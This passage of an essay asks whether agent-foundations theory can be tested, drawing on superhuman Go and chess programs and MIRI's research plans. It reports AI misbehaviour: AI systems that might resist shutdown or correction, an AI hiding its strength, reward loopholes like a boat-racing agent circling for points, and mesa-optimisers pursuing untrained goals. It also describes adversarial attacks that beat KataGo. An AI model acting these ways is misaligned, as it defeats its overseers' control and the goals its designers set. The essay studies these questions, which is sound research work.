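Other philosophers examined the theorem. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general version that does not assume difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s no alternatives argument*, objected that the proof cannot convince anyone who does not already accept confirmation without empirical evidence. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objected that a failed search for alternatives matters much only if we rig the starting probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No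 Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, answered that the starting probabilities the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field.

Agent foundations cannot yet meet that last condition. Particle physicists can argue that their judgement about the next theory deserves some trust because a run of their earlier theories passed tests. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) makes a similar comparison for superdeterminism, a proposal about quantum mechanics on which experimenters' choices of what to measure are not independent of the particles they measure. It finds that superdeterminism's supporters cannot use the no-alternatives argument as string theorists do, partly because they have not made clear what the theory would achieve. Altair, who has no finished theory, is in an even weaker position.

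Agent foundations does best on unexpected explanation. Mathematicians first used expected utility to analyse gambling, and economists, statisticians and biologists have since applied it to problems it wasn't developed for. These successes are a reason to take the idealisation seriously, but they are weaker evidence about whether a trained AI will approximate it, because they involved other kinds of agent.

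Engineers would also have to trust the theory in a way that nobody has to trust string theory. Rovelli remarked that no sensible person would entrust her life to one of string theory's predictions. A warning can be worth heeding at fairly low confidence, but agent foundations is also supposed to help people build a safe superintelligence, and there everyone's life would depend on it.

### Altair's own precedents

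Altair's first precedent is cosmology, and he does not rely on string theory. Cosmologists worked out a precise theory of the origin of the universe without being able to intervene in it, but they could observe plenty of evidence. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found faint microwave radiation coming from every direction, which Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted in 1948 as the remains of a hot early universe. The discovery discredited the steady-state theory, in which the universe has no beginning. Ellis and Silk count that theory among the elegant ideas that led researchers astray. Satellites have since mapped variations in that radiation of about one part in 100,000, and any theory of the early universe has to reproduce the map.

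Like cosmology, agent foundations cannot experiment on its main subject. But cosmologists can see the early universe, because its light is still arriving, while nobody can see a superintelligence. Researchers can observe people, animals and present AI models. If cosmology is the precedent, a theory of agents should have to fit those, as the critics in his comment section asked.

His second precedent is nuclear physics. Physicists, he says, got the first nuclear reactions and detonations "(mostly) right on the first try". They had spent years making small-scale measurements. Before Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, they had built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite, none of which could sustain a reaction, and measured how neutrons multiplied in them. As the final pile grew, they took readings and predicted the layer at which its reaction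 would sustain itself. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos found that reactor-made plutonium split spontaneously much more often than earlier samples had. A bomb that fired one piece of this plutonium into another would have gone off too early and fizzled, so the laboratory dropped that design for plutonium and switched to the one it tested in July 1945.

Fermi's small piles could not sustain a chain reaction, but he could still learn from them by measuring the number of new neutrons per neutron absorbed and following it upward until he had a pile that worked. This is an awkward precedent for someone who says that existing models can't teach him anything because they do not display the phenomenon he studies. If agent foundations had a comparable quantity for agency, present models would be the obvious place to measure it.

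Experience did not protect the bomb designers from surprise either. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got about 15. They had treated lithium-7, which made up more than half the lithium in the fuel, as almost inert. Under the fast neutrons of the explosion it broke apart and made tritium, which fed the reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Castle Bravo supports Soares and Fallenstein's fear that a powerful system will do something nobody modelled. But it also weakens the hope of preventing this by theory alone, because these physicists had a far better theory of their subject than anyone has of agents, and they were still surprised by a reaction they had not measured under those conditions.

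Computability is the precedent that suits Altair best, and it shows that good work can be done before the hardware exists. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and proved that there are precise questions no such machine can answer. No experiment could overturn that proof. Altair adds that people invented programming languages capable of expressing any computation before they built computers that could run them, and that much of the theory of quantum computing also came before the machines.

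But Turing's claim that his machine could do anything a person could do by following fixed rules was not a theorem. He argued for it by examining what a human clerk does with a pencil and squared paper, so he had real examples of what he was defining. The claim gained support when Alonzo Church's very different definition turned out to cover exactly the same calculations. Altair says that once researchers had the right definition of computation, they no longer needed to check it against reality. He also writes that the field is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones for agents. His best precedent therefore describes a stage that agent foundations will not reach until several definitions of an agent converge, as Turing's and Church's did.

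The anonymous critic under Altair's post pointed out that people need experience to learn that computability theory matters in practice, and where it stops mattering. A proof may show that an algorithm is efficient in the mathematician's sense, meaning that its running time does not explode as the problem grows, even though it is far too slow to use. Programmers find this out at little risk by running it. Altair expects the equivalent test of a powerful agent to be fatal, so he needs an earlier check more than Turing did.

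### The comparison with string theory

Altair rejected Nate Showell's comparison of agent foundations with string theory, which Showell had modelled on the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's criticisms of string theory. Showell argued that both fields choose subjects that can't be tested by experiment, and that they use what we can observe mainly as targets to fit their models to. For string theory these targets are known particles, and for agent foundations they are humans and present AI. He added that early computer scientists could at least expect to run experiments one day.

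Altair replied that he wants a theory of agency in general. Showell answered that, whatever the field's goal, its method was to reason about idealised superintelligence. Altair denied that most researchers in the field work that way, and named Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and John Wentworth among those who mostly do not. If he is right, the field has less excuse than string theory for a lack of tests, because a theory of ordinary agency can be checked against ordinary agents.

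The comparison with string theory also makes agent foundations look better than it should in one respect, because agent foundations has no set of measured numbers that a candidate theory must reproduce. String theorists have to recover gravity and quantum mechanics as physicists already know them. One commenter, Noosphere89, defended string theory by saying that it agrees with everything observed so far. Another, Mitchell Porter, was more guarded. He explained that many versions contain the right kinds of particle, usually along with others nobody has seen, and that the real test is whether a version gives the measured masses, which are hard to calculate.

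Nobody is about to build a collider as large as string theory needs, but several companies are trying to build superintelligence. Showell's remark that agent foundations can expect no experiments is therefore doubtful. The experiment may well happen, and Altair's difficulty is that he wants the theory finished before it does.

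## Superhuman Go and chess programs

Programs already play a few board games better than people can. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and Go programs have become much stronger since. They are not superintelligent, because they can only play a game. But several claims in agent foundations apply to anything that pursues an outcome more skilfully than people can, so researchers can test those claims on game programs now.

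Most of these programs work in the same way. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses both to explore likely continuations, a process called tree search, and plays the best move it finds. It improves by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its outputs come closer to the moves chosen through search and to the actual result. AlphaGo began by learning from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, and AlphaZero applied the same method to chess. KataGo, which plays Go, and Leela Chess Zero are free programs of the same kind.

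### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky once asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays chess better than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell from their moves, and in any position he would guess the same next move for both, whichever looks best to him. But he expects Kasparov to win, and he could turn out to be wrong about that. He compared this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he expects to reach the airport because he knows his friend is trying to get there and trusts him to find the way.

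Warnings about superintelligence have to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, because nobody can say in advance what plan a much more intelligent AI would follow. Results from game programs partly support such predictions. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, AlphaZero played 1,200 chess games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and lost 5 of 600 with the white pieces and 19 of 600 with the black. Someone who knew no chess could have bet on AlphaZero not to lose and been right 98% of the time. A bet on it to win would usually have lost, because most of the games were draws.

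AlphaZero was also superhuman only when both sides started equal. Its Elo rating was about 3,500, and the best human's is around 2,850. The Elo formula predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings, and a lead of 650 points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−650/400)) ≈ 0.98 per game. But a pawn is worth something like 200 points, so the lead amounts to a little over three pawns, or about a knight. This conversion is crude and probably underrates the programs, since versions of Leela trained to play with a handicap have beaten grandmasters in fast games after giving up a knight. Still, skill can't overcome a large enough handicap, and a newly built superintelligence would start with far fewer resources than humanity has.

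People also know what a chess program is trying to achieve, because its programmers defined winning. If an AI's goal comes out of a training process that nobody fully understands, the prediction that it will achieve that goal has much less content. Instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same subgoals, is supposed to supply the missing content.

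### Whether a superhuman player leaves openings

Lee Sedol came to regard Go programs as an "entity that cannot be defeated", as quoted in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. During Lee's 2016 match against AlphaGo, Yudkowsky went beyond predicting the winner. He wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that if a human expert thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, we should conclude that the expert is wrong. He compared people who believe they can spot AlphaGo's mistakes to people who believe they can see an exploitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, generalizes the point to any "efficient" agent. It argues that we should doubt a human who proposes to outdo such an agent at least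 as much as an economist doubts an uncle who boasts of predicting General Motors' share price.

Yudkowsky posted his claim while AlphaGo was winning the third game. It lost the fourth after some strange moves, and he added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated the post. He wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that people would know for sure in a few years, when they could study debugged and unambiguously superhuman Go programs. He thought chess programs had left the buggy stage years before. This was a proper way to postpone a test, because he named the kind of system that would settle the question and said roughly when it would exist.

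KataGo seemed to be such a system. Its author, David Wu, published it in 2019, and professionals used it as a practice partner and to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions and met stronger ones as it improved.

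The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. But it won by a sort of technicality, leaving KataGo in positions where KataGo would pass and then passing too, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules put the adversary ahead. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

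So they trained another adversary against the repaired KataGo, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it, a method that does not depend on scoring. For most of such a game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Against KataGo with 4,096 steps of search per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, it won 97.3% of a thousand games. At ten million steps, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of fifty games. Yet amateurs beat the adversary easily.

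Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method from the adversary's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. Wang and colleagues add that he won after giving a KataGo-based bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat any opponent. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

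Wu's explanation is that the network had learned a shortcut for counting liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. A group dies when it has none. The network passes information from each point only to neighbouring points, layer by layer, so it could count liberties by having each stone add its own to the running total from the stones beside it. This works on a chain with two ends, but on a ring the count can go round repeatedly and include the same liberties several times, so a doomed group looks safe. Large rings are very rare in ordinary games, so training did little to correct the error.

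Wu began to train KataGo on such positions in December 2022, and the old adversary soon stopped winning. More training restored it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two further defences. In one of them they repeated the contest for nine rounds, training KataGo against the latest adversary and then a new adversary against the improved KataGo. For the other they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It was good enough to win two games out of three against professionals. All the adversaries in this table used some version of the ring:

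| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

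They also found another type of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and loses as a result. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps, though it did worse against deeper search. The vision transformer's losses suggest that Wu's account of how information travels is at most a partial explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to discover a blind spot that both sides share.

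The defences did help. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games at 512 steps of search but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and over the nine rounds the attacks took eighteen times as much computing as the defences. So KataGo might become safe if someone found faster ways to generate attacks, or trained it against a varied population of opponents.

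The empirical part of the claim about efficient agents is that a strong enough player becomes efficient, and KataGo is far stronger than any human but did not. No program could be a counterexample to the rest of the claim if "efficient" just means having no flaw that humans can find, because a program with such a flaw wouldn't be efficient. The claim did hold in one way, since it took a computer to find KataGo's flaws, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited them in three years of public use. Chess programs have held up better in ordinary play, as Yudkowsky said, though they still misjudge some fortresses, positions in which the side with fewer pieces can't lose if it simply keeps its defensive setup.

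A defender can answer that a superintelligence would notice after one loss that something was wrong, as a human would, whereas KataGo repeats the mistake until somebody retrains it. That is plausible, but it adds a condition to the 2016 test, which required only a debugged and unambiguously superhuman program. The result should still lower one's confidence that superhuman skill alone removes exploitable weaknesses. The attackers also had the advantage of playing as many games as they liked against an opponent that never learned from them. The builders of a superintelligence could perhaps practise against copies of it in the same way, but the rest of humanity couldn't.

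The same finding supports another of the field's claims. KataGo had passed every ordinary test of playing strength while still containing a basic error about Go, the kind of hidden fault that worried Soares and Fallenstein.

### Search that nobody programmed

KataGo searches ahead because programmers wrote a search procedure. Agent foundations researchers have worried that training might produce a network that searches for plans without being programmed to. Evan Hubinger and colleagues named this possibility mesa-optimisation in 2019 and warned that such a network might pursue a goal other than the one it was trained on. Researchers can now examine whether training ever produces internal search by looking inside networks.

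Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network with the tree search switched off. They chose tactical puzzles with one best line of play, in which the right move is hard to find without looking ahead. They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how much less likely the correct move became. Values attached to the squares where later moves in the winning line would land had an unusually large effect. Removing a single connection that carries information from a later move's square back to the square of the immediate move also badly damaged the network's choice. The researchers then trained a simple probe on the network's internal values, and it correctly predicted the best move two turns ahead in 92% of these positions.

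This shows look-ahead along one line of play, but they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which search in the full sense requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, although how much it does so varies greatly with the position.

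The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can ruin a level with one wrong push. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that learned by trial and reward, without being given a planning procedure or a model of the game. They found a plan inside the network that let them predict its actions about fifty steps ahead, and changing the plan changed what the network did. The plan gets longer and better during the first few steps of a level. The network often walks in circles at the start, which gives it more time to compute before it has to commit to a plan, and the researchers showed that training rewards this.

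A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained part of the mechanism. Certain sets of the network's internal values each represent one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets by applying learned patterns that encode how each push changes a box's position, and it puts negative values at obstacles. This is recognisably a planning algorithm, and the network learned it in training without help.

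So the people who worried that training could produce internal planning were right. Someone who believed neural networks only store rules of thumb would have thought this result unlikely. But it shows only that such planning is possible, in games that reward looking ahead more than most tasks do, and Jenner and colleagues caution against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from it. No one found a plan aimed at something training had not rewarded, which is the dangerous part of the prediction.

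Finding a planner inside a network also doesn't show that the planner determines the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis of Leela on "forgotten" puzzles, whose solution appears partway through the network's computation and is gone by the end. On these puzzles, the look-ahead can work normally and still be overridden by the network's learned preference for moves that are usually good. A theory that treats an AI as one planner with one goal would predict the wrong move in such cases. These networks better fit Nate Soares's expectation that the first artificial minds will be a mess.

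### Why a Go program does not guard its off switch

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines Omohundro's "AI Drives" paper, the origin of instrumental convergence, as one of five well-known predictions about AI. If it is a prediction, AlphaZero seems to be a counterexample. AlphaZero is better at winning its games than any human, yet it has never tried to stop anyone from switching it off.

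A reader of Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, gave the usual reply that self-preservation is useless in the world of a Go board, though not in the real world. The reply holds up, because the program's network takes in only the position and its search considers only legal moves. If an operator will pull the plug before the end of the game with probability p, whatever the program plays, then each move's chance of leading to a win shrinks by the same factor, 1 − p, and the best move stays the same. Even a perfect player would therefore gain nothing by taking the shutdown into account.

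This scope condition follows from the original argument, which is about agents that can foresee being switched off and do something to prevent it. Yudkowsky also applied it when that meant giving up an example that seemed to support him. In 2016 AlphaGo seemed to be playing nearly even games until it won at the end, which looks a lot like an AI hiding its strength until it is ready. He called it a "nice accidental illustration" but explained that it was not the phenomenon he feared, because AlphaGo probably had no model of humans and wasn't deceiving anyone.

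Something like instrumental convergence occurs within the games. A chess program protects its queen although the rules reward only checkmate. But AlphaGo would give up visible territory that human players like to secure and win by half a point, because a larger margin did not improve its chance of winning. The programs pursue whatever helps them win their particular game. Any chess player would have expected this without a theory of agents, so it hardly counts as evidence for one.

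Defenders who give this reply can't also cite AlphaZero as support on this point, because a program's skill at Go, however great, is not evidence about whether an AI will resist shutdown. According to the reply, a system that would provide such evidence has to plan, have information about its own off switch, and have some way to reach it. A language model that runs commands on a company's computers can easily meet the last two conditions.

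### AlphaZero as evidence, and language models

Defenders of agent foundations have treated game programs as relevant evidence. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities. Hanson doubted that a new design would matter much compared with accumulated knowledge and the specialised parts that many companies would supply. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side because it discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, passed the human level after three days of self-play, and had a simpler design than its predecessors. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against its speed, because events were more extreme than his own position.

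The new essay did not persuade Hanson. He had already answered a similar claim on his blog, Overcoming Bias, by arguing that big leaps in innovation are rare and that most value comes from many small ones. He replied that one capable system with one simple tool is little evidence either way. He suggested collecting evidence from the strongest and broadest systems available, even if they were far below human level, but no very broad systems existed in 2017.

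In 2021, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long written conversation with Richard Ngo, which the two published. He said "I sure shifted a lot over events like Alpha Zero" and over deep learning in general. He thought his old argument that an AI might improve itself explosively was still correct, but fast progress had come in a duller way, from more computing power. He called the old argument a correct one about the wrong subject matter. Ngo answered that anyone who forecasts from such an argument is also assuming that nothing else will make it irrelevant, so the forecast fails if something does.

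There is a respectable case for learning this much from AlphaZero and nothing from language models. AlphaZero was trained only to win, and it picks moves by their consequences, so within its games it is the kind of system the theory describes. A language model may sound kind only because the people whose text it learned from often do, and that needn't carry over to an AI that learned to pursue outcomes from scratch. Also, one example is enough to show that an AI can go far beyond human skill in days without human teachers, while even many well-behaved language models may not show that powerful AI will have good goals.

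That case is only about goals. Yudkowsky based his conclusions about the speed of progress on deep learning in general as well as on AlphaZero. Anyone who follows Hanson's advice to study the strongest and broadest systems must now study language models.

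## MIRI's changes of research plan, 2014 to 2024

MIRI published research plans throughout the decade before ChatGPT, so readers can check whether defenders of agent foundations decided that their theory was about superintelligence only after ChatGPT was released. If they did, they were amending the theory to fit the evidence. The plans also show how far a small group got with mathematics and why it stopped.

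### The agenda of December 2014

The agenda first appeared as a paper with "superintelligence" in its title. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, asked six questions. Three of them concern an agent that is part of its own world, mathematical claims it has not yet proved, and successors smarter than itself. The others are:

- How should an agent choose when others can predict its choice, or run the same program?
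- How could people build an agent that does not resist correction or shutdown?
- How could an agent learn what people value from examples?

Most of the paper is about how an agent reasons and chooses. Correction and human values get little more than a page each.

One question in this work was how an AI could trust a smarter successor that it designs. The parent AI cannot work out in advance everything its successor will do, because then the successor would be no smarter, so it needs some general reason for trust. Suppose the successor acts only after proving from certain axioms that the action is safe, and the parent accepts the same axioms. The parent would like to infer that any action the successor can prove safe is safe.

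A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle. Here S means "this action is safe" and □S means "the axioms prove S". Löb showed that if the axioms prove "if □S, then S", they also prove S. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if □L, then S".

1. Suppose the axioms prove L. Then they prove "if □L, then S". They can also check their own proofs, so they prove □L, and therefore S. The axioms are strong enough to follow this reasoning, so they prove "if □L, then □S".
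2. By assumption they prove "if □S, then S". Joining the two gives "if □L, then S".
3. That is equivalent to L, so the axioms prove L.
4. They therefore prove □L, and by step 2 they prove S.

Because the argument uses no facts about the action, a parent that trusts its successor's proofs in general can prove that every action is safe, including a disastrous one. The parent can avoid this by giving its successor slightly weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. MIRI's researchers found partial solutions.

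Soares and Fallenstein expected the objection that a practical AI would reason with probabilities rather than formal proofs. They answered that many of the same obstacles had turned up in early attempts to combine logic with probability. Present AI systems don't decide whether to trust a successor by proving theorems about it, so we can learn little about them from Löb's theorem, and nobody knows whether it will matter for a superintelligence.

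### Dating the scope condition

The original paper is about smarter-than-human systems from its first page. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand the problems that "an intelligent system embedded within reality" would face. They wrote that theory sometimes follows application, but that where mistakes can be fatal "it is crucial that the theory come first". To illustrate a missing concept, they used Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a chess move does not. He was right that the Turk was a fraud, but he lacked the idea of searching a tree of possible moves.

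In a later revision, which has "Agent Foundations" in its title, Soares and Fallenstein wrote instead of problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face. Both wordings concern future systems. The claim that the theory is about superintelligence therefore dates back to at least December 2014. That is more than three years before OpenAI's first GPT model and almost eight before ChatGPT, so nobody invented the claim to explain away the good behavior of chatbots.

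Neither wording specifies how advanced a system must be to qualify or excludes systems that learn from data. In May 2016, MIRI called the agenda "agnostic" about whether smarter-than-human systems would resemble the machine learning of the day (MIRI, 2016). So a defender who says that language models are the wrong kind of system is adding a condition that the agenda did not contain.

Parts of the agenda also apply more widely than the deferral reply suggests. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that almost all practical reasoning involves uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. If so, a theory of such reasoning should have implications for any program that must guess an answer it cannot compute.

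They gave a short section to the possibility that their work would prove irrelevant, which they called "a hazard of any attempt to do work in advance". They argued that starting early was wiser than trying to develop all the theory at the last minute. This is a reasonable case for pursuing a theory, in Laudan's sense of pursuit, but they did not say how anyone could tell if the work had become irrelevant.

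A reader in the LessWrong discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced machines existed. The reader wrote that safety and capability "must co-evolve" and that, in their experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Within three years MIRI was hiring software engineers to try out its ideas, which suggests that it had also come to see some value in prototypes.

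### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

In 2016 MIRI began a second research agenda for the case in which smarter-than-human AI resembles the machine learning of the time. It explained that progress in deep learning suggested fairly simple methods might be very powerful. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), researchers would spend about half their time on the new agenda and half on agent foundations. MIRI had become less sure what kind of AI would arrive, but it had not found a fault in agent foundations.

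*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed eight problems, several of which researchers could study on existing programs. One was how a learning system can notice that its training examples leave a question open. If every training photograph with a tank was taken on a cloudy day and every one without a tank on a sunny day, the system should ask for help when it sees a tank in sunshine. Another was how to make a system stop once it has done a job well enough, instead of using ever more resources to do it slightly better.

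MIRI's researchers still required any solution to work on systems much more capable than those of 2016, which ruled out methods that depended on the AI failing to notice something. But they also claimed that a more capable version of an ordinary learning program may do worse at what its designers want, because it is better at finding loopholes in how they score it. Researchers could look for this without a superintelligence. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program, trained on points in a boat-racing game, that had learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. This case shows that loopholes matter, but testing the claim itself requires comparing weaker and stronger programs.

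MIRI remained pessimistic about machine learning as a way to build safe AI. In the online discussion *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, one of its representatives described the designs that people could align as a small target in the vast space of possible smarter-than-human systems. Hitting that target would probably require methods with a better theoretical basis than machine learning had. On this view, present methods might well produce a superintelligence, so the systems they produce are relevant to the theory, but nobody would understand those systems well enough to trust them.

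Jessica Taylor, who led the new agenda, and her co-author Patrick LaVictoire left MIRI in 2017, and MIRI did little further work on the agenda.

### What MIRI's own scores show

Each year, Soares forecast how much progress MIRI would make on the main problem areas and later scored the result. The figures below, from MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), use a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). Each score reflects the largest single result in its area.

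| Area | 2015 forecast | 2015 result | 2016 forecast | 2016 result | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and agents that are part of their world | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a smarter successor | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerance of designers' errors | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying human values | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI rated its own work, but the pattern is still informative. In both years, the abstract topics met or beat the forecasts, while work on tolerating errors, which includes the problem of an AI that resists shutdown, fell well short. The machine-learning agenda was mainly about errors and values, so the new approach had not helped much by the end of its first year.

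The largest result was logical induction, which MIRI's researchers published in September 2016. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market and adjusts them so that no trader with a reasonably quick strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. As a result, the method learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a very distant digit of pi being a 7, until it has time to calculate the digit. It is far too slow to run in practice. According to MIRI, the new techniques also led to most of the unexpected progress on trusting a successor.

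Logical induction shows that work on the 2014 problems could yield real mathematics without experiments. Soares later claimed only that logical induction gave "at least a clue" to why we use words like "probably" about mathematics.

### The engineering years

In April 2017 MIRI said it was changing priorities because its senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in general reasoning, would probably come sooner than they had believed. They pointed to growing investment, the stated ambitions of the leading laboratories, and AlphaGo, which had succeeded without a great conceptual advance. They still thought it quite possible that nobody would build AGI by 2035.

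MIRI concluded from this that if AGI comes soon, it will probably share more features with present machine learning, because researchers will have had less time to replace current methods. This counts against the deferral reply, because by the same reasoning, anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years should expect to learn more from present models than someone who expects it in a century.

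By late 2017 MIRI wanted to explore some of its ideas "in implementation" and was looking for software engineers (*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, 2017). In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described a little of the work. Its aims included finding a new basis for optimisation (the process by which a learning system improves itself) that people could understand from the start, and running experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into code. The engineers would build software to test the researchers' intuitions. Soares said much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians.

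The main reason he gave was that this work could absorb more people. Agent foundations had needed a rare type of mathematician, while many good engineers could help with the new directions. He also had more money to spend and thought there was little time. He did not mention any failed test, and agent foundations continued alongside the new work.

Outsiders could not judge the engineering work, because MIRI had decided to keep new results private by default. One reason it gave was fear of speeding up AGI. Soares wrote that, for the moment, people had to recognise the progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. He said that he and his colleagues had long-term models of which early achievements would indicate progress, but he did not list those achievements. He also wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In the same document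 he said that he had solved the original version of the problem of trusting a successor, and that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

In December 2020, two years later, Soares wrote that the push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. This was the frankest admission in any of MIRI's plans, and it ended the institute's most expensive programme. But the people who judged this way of building AI had also thought of it, and they had published no criterion for its success or failure, so readers could not tell which ideas had gone wrong. The failure also gave no evidence for or against the claims about superintelligence.

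### "Embedded Agency"

The best-known agent foundations work of those years was "Embedded Agency", a public illustrated series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed it beside the announcement of the institute's engineering work. The series contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold a complete model of the game in his head. Emmy can't model all of her world, because she is smaller than it and made of the same stuff, and other parts of it may be predicting her. She may also want to improve herself or build a helper, and parts of her may work against each other.

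Most of the 2014 questions reappear here as difficulties for Emmy. People are in her situation too, and so is an AI agent that runs on a computer whose files it can edit, so the situation is not peculiar to superintelligences. Demski and Garrabrant presented the work mainly as an attempt to remove confusions about what an agent is, rather than as engineering for safe AI. Garrabrant wrote that curiosity drew him to these problems, as well as the risk from AI.

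Soares defended the same aim in 2018 with an example about infinity. As a ten-year-old he could not think about it without contradicting himself, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700, but a student today can, because later mathematicians developed better concepts. On this view, a good theory of agents would first of all stop researchers from talking nonsense. That benefit is real but hard to measure, because confused people may feel that they understand.

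He then tried to say which AI systems would present the full problem. Deep Blue and AlphaGo reason about a small abstract world, and some dangers do not arise until a system is "reasoning about the real world". He asked what that means, and why a hunter-gatherer's ideas about a forest full of spirits should count as reasoning about the real world when ideas about a chessboard do not. He could not answer, and he concluded that he and his colleagues still could not name the alignment problem precisely. This shows why the scope condition is so hard to apply. Unless its proponents can say which systems it covers, they can't identify an observation that would test it.

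### The turn to policy in 2024

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced in January 2024 that policy and public communication would probably matter more to the institute than research. His reasons were that MIRI thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and that politicians and the public had been far more willing to listen than it had expected. In a late 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they had expected.

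So present language models changed MIRI's view of timing and helped to change its strategy. MIRI can consistently accept this while holding that the same models' good behaviour is little evidence about a superintelligence's goals. But their influence on its strategy counts against the claim that present models have no bearing on the theory at all.

Bourgon also reported that Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They preferred to find ways of making people smarter first and then leave the problem to those people. One colleague disagreed with the change of strategy and argued that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run.

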